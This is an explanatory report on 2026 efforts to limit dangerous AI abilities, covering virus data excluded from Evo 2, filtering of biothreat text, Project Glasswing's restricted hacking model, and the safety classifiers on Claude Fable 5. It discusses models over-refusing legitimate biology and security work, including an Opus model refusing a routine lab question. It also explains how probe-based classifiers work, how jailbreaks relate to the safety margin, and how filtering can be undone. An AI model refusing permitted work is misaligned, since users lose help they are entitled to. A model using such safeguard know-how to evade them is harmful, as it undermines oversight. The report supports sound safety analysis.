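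The loss was very uneven, though. The researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations got worse for only one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. The models had been best at retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. In the basic task of predicting missing parts of a protein, most of the loss was on human viruses outside the researchers' list of pathogens of concern. Excluding viruses to prevent a pandemic may mostly affect people who study HIV.

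### What virologists could have done with it

Predicting how a mutation affects a viral protein is useful for at least three kinds of medical work. Vaccine designers want to target parts of the virus that can't change much without losing their function. Developers of antibody treatments want to know which mutations would stop the antibody from binding. Public health agencies, which may receive thousands of virus sequences a week during an outbreak, want to know which new variants to worry about.

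A related use is to predict from a newly discovered virus's genome whether it could infect people. Researchers built EvoMIL for this purpose, using an older protein model whose training data included some viral proteins. They reported a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *An improved dataset for predicting mammal infecting viruses from genetic sequence information* cautions that the older model may have been trained on some of the test viruses, which would inflate the score.

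Virologists complain about the gap in the training data. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a virus-specific model called LucaVirus, attributes the limited use of models like Evo 2 in virology to a mixture of technical and biosafety problems. But nobody has shown that a vaccine came late or that an agency missed a variant because of an exclusion. Specialised models like LucaVirus also make up for some of the loss. Excluding viruses could therefore harm medicine, but nobody has measured that harm or the number of attacks prevented.

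### Removing text about biological threats

A chatbot can explain biology in plain language, so it might help someone who couldn't make sense of the output of a DNA model like Evo 2. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training text could keep a language model from learning about biological threats. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

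Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list related to biological threats. It passed more than 90% of documents without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the documents that contained at least two of the terms, and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous topics.

The second stage, the classifier, used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about one in twelve. In the final phase of training, this removed 9.4% of documents, compared with 5.0% when the classifier was used. The classifier had therefore classed nearly half of the documents flagged in that phase as harmless. Keywords alone are a crude filter, and better filters could remove fewer harmless documents.

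O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of questions about related but harmless knowledge, so that they didn't have to handle truly dangerous information. They first had to clean up the questions, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models with a different safeguard added after training. The researchers found no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

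The effect also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics. That is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand, though O'Brien and colleagues admit it is not very large in absolute terms. Later work, including by Maiwald and colleagues, found that such exclusions can be at least partly undone.

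O'Brien and colleagues found another limit to filtering. When they gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it could use the passage about as well as an unfiltered model could. A model that can search the web may therefore find what its developer removed. The researchers reply that someone with a search tool could find the same page without the model, so the model adds little. That is fair when the person needs one fact from one page, but less so when the model can collect facts from many pages and explain how they fit together.

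The study's models were also small and weak even by the standards of 2025, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether someone could carry out an attack. Filtering seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models weren't reliably harder to prompt into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model can produce rude text without any special knowledge.

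### Whether the gap is worth having

Supporters of exclusion argue that leaving a narrow gap in the training data does little harm. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, presents the Evo 2 results as good news because the model stayed useful for everything else. Supporters also point out that every copy of the model has the same gap. Users could delete Stable Diffusion's safety filter, but they can't switch on knowledge that a model never learned.

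An exclusion can even increase legitimate use. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model openly. If the developers of Evo 2 would otherwise have kept it private, the exclusion gave cancer researchers and crop scientists access to the model without taking anything from virologists. If they would have published it anyway, the exclusion protected everyone but left virologists with a less useful model. People have downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone, so the estimated effect on legitimate use depends heavily on which case is assumed.

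Critics answer that the exclusion hinders a vaccine designer as much as a terrorist. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, its targetedness ratio for work on viruses is about one. The exclusion is then worthwhile only if misuse of the ability would do more harm than medical use would do good. That is quite possible, since an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, but it depends on how likely such a pandemic is, which nobody knows.

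The critics also object that other capable groups will train on the viruses that one developer leaves out. An exclusion binds only the developer who adopts it, and a recent study by the European Commission's research service, *Biological AI models* (Joint Research Centre, 2026), used a dataset of 480 such models. Some developers train on viruses deliberately. The team that built the virus model *Protein Set Transformer* judged the risk of a pandemic to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. A government weapons programme would not publish its reasoning or its model. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily tell what a model can do if it was trained on secret or state-controlled data.

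General-purpose models may also catch up with specialised biology models. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next building block of little-studied bacterial proteins better than any open protein model in the comparison. The main test used bacterial proteins, so it is weak evidence about viruses. But if chatbots come to outperform specialised models, leaving dangerous viruses out of the specialised models' training data will matter less, and more will depend on whether chatbot developers block dangerous biology requests.

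The critics are probably right that states and well-funded laboratories could replace the missing ability, so excluding the data mainly stops people who could use that ability but not replace it. For a DNA model this may be a small group, because turning a sequence into a working virus takes a laboratory and considerable skill. For a language model the group is probably larger, since many more people can follow a clear explanation than can interpret a DNA model's output. Filtering text is therefore more promising against amateurs, provided nobody gives the model the missing material.

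Developers could also limit the gap to the public version of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can remove that part before publishing the model and keep a complete version for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of hosted models could make use of the weakness of filtering by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive information, but only for users they have vetted. Either method would give virologists back much of what they lose, though someone would still have to decide who qualifies as a virologist.

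### Controlling the data instead of the model

Developers currently decide for themselves which viruses to leave out. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is dangerous, so some developers make their best guess. After a 2025 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data to prevent harmful uses of AI.

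*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a five-level plan, with levels based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
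| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains |

Data at Level 0 would stay completely open, and higher levels would have tighter controls. To use the most sensitive data, approved scientists would run their programs inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system. They could take out results that had passed a check, but not the data. Health researchers in England already use such systems to study patients' records, though not to train large AI models. According to The Cognitive Revolution, about 1% of data would face extra restrictions.

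The plan focuses on newly created data, because nobody can recall what is already public. Its supporters say it would make open models safer to publish, since dangerous data would be harder for others to get. It is also much better targeted than the Evo 2 exclusion, because a vaccine laboratory could apply for access while an anonymous user could not. But it assumes that experimental results about what viruses do are especially important for dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, and that the levels would need revising if this works widely.

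Bloomfield, Black and colleagues published a short version of the plan in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026). A blogger at the University of Virginia raised a sympathetic objection in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), pointing out that early research on how mutations in the COVID-19 virus affected its entry into cells and its resistance to antibodies might well have fallen under level 3 or 4. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

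The plan would let expert panels lift the restrictions during an outbreak. The blogger worries that a panel would have had to decide in January 2020, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread and perhaps before the panel had met. Opening the data automatically when a new human virus appears, and letting the panel close it later, would avoid the delay. But it would also release the data when scientists know least about how dangerous the virus is, and closing access later would not remove copies people had already made.

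## Claude Mythos Preview and access for vetted defenders only

The gap in Evo 2's training data took an ability away from every user, whatever they wanted it for. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give a dangerous ability only to people with good reasons to have it. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software first.

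The model was Claude Mythos Preview, and its skill at hacking came from its general skill at programming. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, describes some of the flaws the model had found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The software's maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

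Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. It had 11 named outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release similar models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

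### What a head start is worth

A head start is worth only what defenders repair before attackers gain the same ability. Finding a flaw is the first of five steps:

1. Someone finds a possible flaw.
2. A person confirms that it is real.
3. The finder reports it to the maintainers, the people who look after the program.
4. The maintainers write, test and publish a repair.
5. Users install the repair.

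Nobody is any safer until the last step, and a model like Mythos Preview mainly speeds up the first.

Publishing a repair can also help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, so maintainers have to publish repairs faster. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the median time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours. That median can only cover flaws that are attacked, and most never are. A hospital that takes months to install updates therefore gains little from a quick repair.

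The benefit of repairing only some flaws is also hard to estimate. If a program has 100 equally useful flaws and defenders repair 80, an attacker who needs only one still has 20. But many attacks, like the one on Linux, use several flaws in sequence, and repairing any one of them stops the attack.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Six months would have been plenty of time if they could have kept up with the reports.

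### The first results

Anthropic published its first figures on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The largest figure was for flaws of high or critical severity, of which the partners had found more than 10,000. This is plausible, since it averages about 200 per partner, and the internet company Cloudflare alone reported 400. But the flaws were mostly in the partners' own software, where outsiders couldn't count them, and Anthropic didn't give the total number the partners had repaired.

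Anthropic had also run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. This produced 23,019 candidates, meaning flaws that the model suspected. It rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those:

- 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws.
- 1,094 (62.4%) were real and also as serious as the model thought.

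Fewer than one in ten of the candidates checked was a false alarm, but the model had overestimated the severity of more than a quarter. Anthropic calculated that the 6,202 candidates the model rated as serious would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws if the rest were like those checked. The 90.6% figure doesn't apply to all 23,019 candidates, because the checkers examined only those rated as serious.

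Mozilla's 271 flaws are the firmest result in the update, because Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 150. Two months earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported 22 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could use, had found in two weeks. Anthropic did not publish how long the later search took, so some of the twelvefold increase may come from a longer search.

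Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired only 75. Counting flaws of every severity, it had reported 1,596 and knew of 97 repairs, according to a copy of its public dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low counts. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before the finder publishes the details. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

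### The count in November

By 2 November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw in the May figures. The table compares the May figures with those on the dashboard Anthropic (2026) published that day.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
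| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Even if all 629 repairs had been for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have repaired only 39% of those flaws. Unannounced repairs could raise the figure somewhat, but the first count's early date wasn't the main reason it was low.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 repairs, with only 15 since September. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, took these figures from the status column of a list that Anthropic keeps alongside the dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts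 Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded the dashboard's total in September as 421, so by that measure there had been 208 more repairs since then. VulnCheck's claim that repairs had almost stopped is therefore wrong.

VulnCheck's point about accuracy was stronger. Anthropic's dashboard showed a 94.2% confirmation rate, but Cornelißen notes that the figure covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had checked. It also counts duplicates of known flaws and flaws that the maintainers don't think are worth fixing.

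These numbers leave out the partners' own software, which probably accounts for most of what Project Glasswing found. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) put the total at 129,000 or more verified flaws by October, over three times the number of open-source candidates. An outside measure also points to a large effect. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted entries in the public register of software flaws and found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious ones in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product once a fix is ready, so many of these were probably fixed. Other AI models, which were also improving, would have found some of them.

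### More reports than anyone could handle

Critics such as the Cloud Security Alliance argue that there were always plenty of flaws and too few people to repair them. Anthropic largely agrees. When it announced further help for defenders in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Cornelißen recounts that the maintainers of curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, spent hours in May on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and were left with one minor flaw. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl had published, the maintainers rejected 19, accepted six as minor and had not yet judged nine. In late October, curl began requiring people to report all but the most serious flaws in public because it was getting so many reports. One project can't show how accurate the model is in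 general, but maintainers have to read even the wrong reports before they can reject them.

Anthropic reported in May that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. That was over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had repaired after reports from Anthropic. The companies' staff knew the code and could change it immediately, which seems to have mattered more than having the best model to find flaws.

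This objection also weakens the case for having released Mythos Preview to everyone. Thousands more people would have searched the same open-source code and sent more reports to the same tired volunteers, while criminals searched it too. If repair is the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to pay for repairs. Anthropic took a step towards this in August, when it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. But credits buy the use of a model, and a volunteer with a full-time job usually lacks time. Models can also write repairs, and many of the partners used Mythos Preview to do so, but someone still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything else.

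### Who was left out

Most of the named partners were among the world's largest technology companies. Volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs had no direct access to the model, although attackers could do great damage through such programs. The Linux Foundation was a partner, and other maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme.

Anthropic searched the code on the maintainers' behalf and sent them the results, which helped some of them. For example, the model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and the maintainers fixed it. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. In October Anthropic added *OSS Scanner*, a free service that sends reports directly to projects that sign up. But it accepts mainly established projects with many users, and Anthropic intends it for those that can already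 keep up with serious reports, so struggling projects benefit least.

Among organisations without access, those with their own security staff probably lost most. A regional hospital group, for example, could have used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in its own systems. These organisations could still use public models, but nobody has estimated how many attacks they would have prevented with Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had chosen well.

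### Claims that outsiders could not check

In June the cryptographer Bruce Schneier criticised the whole project in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", found it odd that almost nothing had been repaired and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. A VulnCheck search in April supports the complaint. It found 40 publicly registered flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Project Glasswing.

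Anthropic had good reason to keep its findings secret, since publishing an unrepaired flaw shows attackers how to use it. As a partial solution, it published a hash of each finding, which is a short code calculated from the full text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash. It doesn't prove that the flaw was serious, and the hashes cover only the open-source work.

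The complaint was therefore strongest in the spring and has weakened as Anthropic has published more findings. By November VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 registered flaws to the company. But the partners' totals of 10,000 and later 129,000 still come only from Anthropic and its partners, who all have an interest in the project looking successful.

### Whether other models would have done as well

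Schneier also wrote that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding flaws. If so, withholding it achieved nothing, because attackers could use the others. Some evidence supports Schneier's claim. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public, had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source code with little guidance. When Project Glasswing began, Willison remarked that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws.

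But it is probably wrong as a claim about equality. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, and Mythos Preview found 271 more after Mozilla had dealt with those. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both simulated cyberattacks that the British government's AI Security Institute uses as tests. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that Schneier couldn't be sure of his claim either without the data he said was missing.

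Mythos Preview's lead over public models was much wider in exploiting flaws than in finding them. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a test of finding known flaws, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. On tests of turning flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 72.4% of the time, while the models then on the market scored close to zero. The best argument for the restriction is that public models could do a good part of a defender's work but little of an attacker's, because a defender can often repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the restriction had a high targetedness ratio while that gap lasted.

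### OpenAI's version

OpenAI soon faced the same decision. In June 2026 the US government reportedly asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. In September it restricted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on its own initiative. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. It could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

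OpenAI planned to release Astra to everyone but keep its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Anthropic's first step was more restrictive. It withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, so programmers with no interest in security couldn't use a model that had the best scores of any on several programming tests. They waited about two months for Claude Fable 5, a public version that blocked most security work.

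A narrower restriction has its own drawbacks, because software has to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. It also admitted that the limits would prevent some businesses and public agencies from repairing their systems.

By early November OpenAI had a special model for defenders, GPT-6 Cyber. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that it was open only to vetted members of a programme called Daybreak Red, and that security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were using it. O'Shei objects that large companies have the resources to go through such vetting, while the open-source projects they depend on do not. All three had also used Mythos Preview. A second model may find flaws that the first missed, but the programme did more for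 defenders who already had help than for those who had none.

The table shows how access widened at both companies in 2026.

| Company and date | What it offered | Who qualified | Time until the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 named partners and over 40 others with critical software | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic, 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, mostly ones where an attack could affect over 100 million people | 11 weeks |
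| Anthropic, 21 August | Scans and suggested repairs from Mythos 5, with no direct access to the model | Business customers, for their own code | Nearly 7 weeks |
| Anthropic, 6 October | Mythos 5.1, with three levels of safeguards | Vetted security professionals | Open-ended |
| OpenAI, 1 September | Astra's strongest hacking abilities | A small group of testers | About 2 months |
| OpenAI, by 6 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Vetted defenders | Open-ended |

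The August step was a clever way to widen access without much vetting. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest danger comes from users who can give the model any instruction. A customer who gets only a list of flaws and suggested repairs can't tell the model to write an attack. An intruder who had stolen a company's code could still learn from the list, but would have to get past Anthropic's checks on misuse.

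In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individual researchers can apply for the first level, which covers work such as analysing malicious software, according to a summary for Korean developers, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Only organisations can get the second level, which covers testing a client's defences by attacking them. Independent researchers therefore had to wait six months to apply for access that Microsoft had from the first day.

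### What the head start bought

The defenders' lead was shorter than it might have been, because OpenAI had a roughly similar model within five months of Project Glasswing's launch. But OpenAI restricted its model too, so attackers did not gain the ability then, and open-weight models were still some months behind.

In that time the partners with their own engineers seem to have fixed many flaws. Mozilla certainly did, and in May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. When a company fixes a browser or an operating system, it protects everyone who installs the update, including people who were never offered the model. Excluding most defenders therefore does less harm than it appears to.

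Open-source software gained much less. Between early September and early November, maintainers repaired about 26 of the reported flaws a week, and about 4,460 were still waiting. At that rate, repairing the rest would take more than three years, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some reports are wrong or trivial, so the real backlog is smaller, but maintainers could hardly have cleared it in a few more months of secrecy.

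It is harder to tell whether the head start prevented attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 registered flaws it traced to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. The same figure could mean that defenders repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the head start. Attackers ignore most flaws, so a low number was likely either way. A better test would compare attacks on the partners' products with attacks on similar products whose makers had no access, but nobody has published such a comparison.

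## Claude Fable 5 and the blocking of biology and cybersecurity requests

By early June 2026 about 200 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, and everyone else was still waiting for a model of similar strength. On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strict safety classifiers. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity classifiers, went only to the partners in Project Glasswing. Most people could now use a model of this strength, with restrictions that depended on what they asked.

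Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

### What happens to a request

The new classifiers cover four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how the cybersecurity check works:

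1. A probe, which is a simple detector, monitors Fable 5's internal activity in every conversation.
2. If the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation.
3. The system combines the two results and either lets Fable 5 answer or blocks it.
4. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to the latest Claude Opus model, a weaker one, and the user sees a notice. At launch this was Opus 4.8.

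When software uses Fable 5 directly, a blocked request fails with a stated reason unless the developer has arranged a substitute answer. A false positive can therefore stop an automated job halfway through.

In one test, Anthropic had the model attack known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps out of a possible 300, but nobody had tried to disguise the attacks.

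When a request is wrongly blocked, a weaker model usually answers instead, so the harm is the difference between the two models' answers. Someone who asks what a high potassium reading means probably loses very little. But a drug designer may lose a lot, since Anthropic says Mythos 5 made parts of the company's drug-design work about ten times faster. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time.

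### The safety margin

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of working attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, because classifiers make most of their mistakes on borderline requests, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic calls this range of probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

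The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the classifier can get answers only to requests that are probably harmless, and would need a much better jailbreak to get help with an attack.

In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but its tests of Mythos 5 made it doubt that this was still enough. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of rice against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In another test, Mythos 5 was better than a specialised protein model at predicting whether altered viral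 shells would assemble, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

These results are worrying, but only six teams took part and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The model was also poor at producing new ideas, and it sometimes carried out a user's plan despite detecting flaws in it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It judged the risk of catastrophe from such weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models. The broad block therefore went further than the threshold alone required.

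Anthropic also had trouble separating dangerous biology from useful biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A request to do this looks much the same whether the person wants to develop a drug or poison someone.

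### One million biology requests

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests about biology, of which 10 are malicious, and a classifier blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the rest. It blocks 9 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 5,600 blocked requests is malicious. The classifier is right about 95% of the time, but malicious requests are so rare that almost all the requests it blocks are harmless.

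That alone doesn't make the classifier a bad idea. Suppose each false positive costs the user $10 in lost time or a worse answer, and each malicious request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm from one malicious request is then $1 million. The table shows the result for these figures and four variations.

| Situation | Harm prevented | Harm to legitimate users | Net gain |
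|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $9 million | $500,000 | $8.5 million |
| 90% of the blocked attackers get equal help elsewhere | $900,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| All of them get equal help elsewhere | $0 | $500,000 | −$500,000 |
| Each malicious request does only $10,000 of harm on average | $90,000 | $500,000 | −$410,000 |
| The classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless requests | $9 million | $75,000 | $8.9 million |

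When the feared harm is catastrophic, the classifier is worth having unless nearly all attackers can get help elsewhere. For smaller harms, its value depends largely on how common malicious requests are. If 1,000 of the million requests were malicious and each would do $10,000 of harm, the classifier would stop 900 and prevent $9 million of harm. Cybercrime is probably more like this, since far more people want to break into computers than to start an epidemic.

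The example treats each request separately, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But building a weapon takes many successful requests, and repeated blocks can draw attention to an account. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Repeated requests also raise the chance that an honest user is interrupted. If each request had a 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, a biologist who sent 20 in an afternoon would have a 64% chance of at least one interruption.

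An attacker might also avoid the classifiers by stealing the model, so the classifiers mainly protect against misuse by Anthropic's own customers. Anthropic thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the biological capabilities without safeguards, though it did not think such states were making this a priority.

### Who lost by it

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, including people writing letters or building websites. If one session in 50 were about biology and the classifiers interrupted every one, they would have interrupted only 2% of all sessions on account of biology. The overall figure could therefore be below 5% even with nearly all biology requests blocked, and Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries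 blocked".

Doctors, patients who wanted help with a laboratory result, and students learning about cells got Opus instead. Researchers lost more, because the stronger model made the most difference in their work.

Security professionals couldn't use Fable 5 to look for flaws in their own programs, which is what Project Glasswing was paying others to do. Anthropic suggested they use Opus 4.8 instead, with looser safeguards for people who passed the company's checks. After the US government's order in June, Anthropic added a classifier that also affected ordinary programmers, because it flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Office work could set off the safeguards too. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, the safeguards intervened in some tasks, and the model scored zero on those.

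The 30-day storage rule was also a problem for businesses with confidential data. Anthropic relaxed it in September for eligible customers, who could again use the model without Anthropic keeping their data.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

Researchers have measured excessive refusal much less thoroughly than they have tested for dangerous abilities. The best study of defensive work is still by Campbell and colleagues, who found that three 2024 models refused 12.2% of requests from students defending computer systems. Those refusals came from the models themselves, whereas Fable 5 also has separate classifiers that can block a request the model would have answered. A low refusal rate for the model therefore doesn't show that the whole system rarely blocks requests. The *System Card* reports that Fable 5 rarely refused harmless requests, but those tests covered subjects such as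 users' wellbeing and political bias, not research biology.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a very small test that researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick ran in September 2026. They asked six models how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in patients' samples. Laboratories use this method when testing samples for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, scored their answers between 60% and 85%. One of the two best answers came from a DeepSeek model and cost five cents, while Opus 5's answer scored 75% and cost $2.15.

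One question can't establish a refusal rate, and Quick both wrote the question and graded the answers. The test also used Opus models, not Fable 5. But the test shows how easily a legitimate user can switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's staff did during their emergency. An attacker could presumably get the same answer but would have little use for it.

Constantinides also complained that Claude's safeguards were erratic. According to bede.im, an Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. A safety margin can justify blocking some harmless questions to catch the dangerous ones, but not blocking a textbook question while allowing one much closer to the danger.

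OpenAI has had similar complaints. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have contracts with OpenAI.

### What Anthropic loosened

On 7 August Anthropic introduced a more precise biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic said this reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. The table shows how the restrictions changed over the year.

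| Date in 2026 | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Almost everything blocked | Finding and exploiting flaws blocked |
| 1 July | No change | More false positives in routine coding |
| 7 August | Everyday health questions, education and more clinical work allowed | No change |
| September, with Fable 5.1 | First vetted scientists get Mythos 5.1 | Finding flaws in source code allowed |
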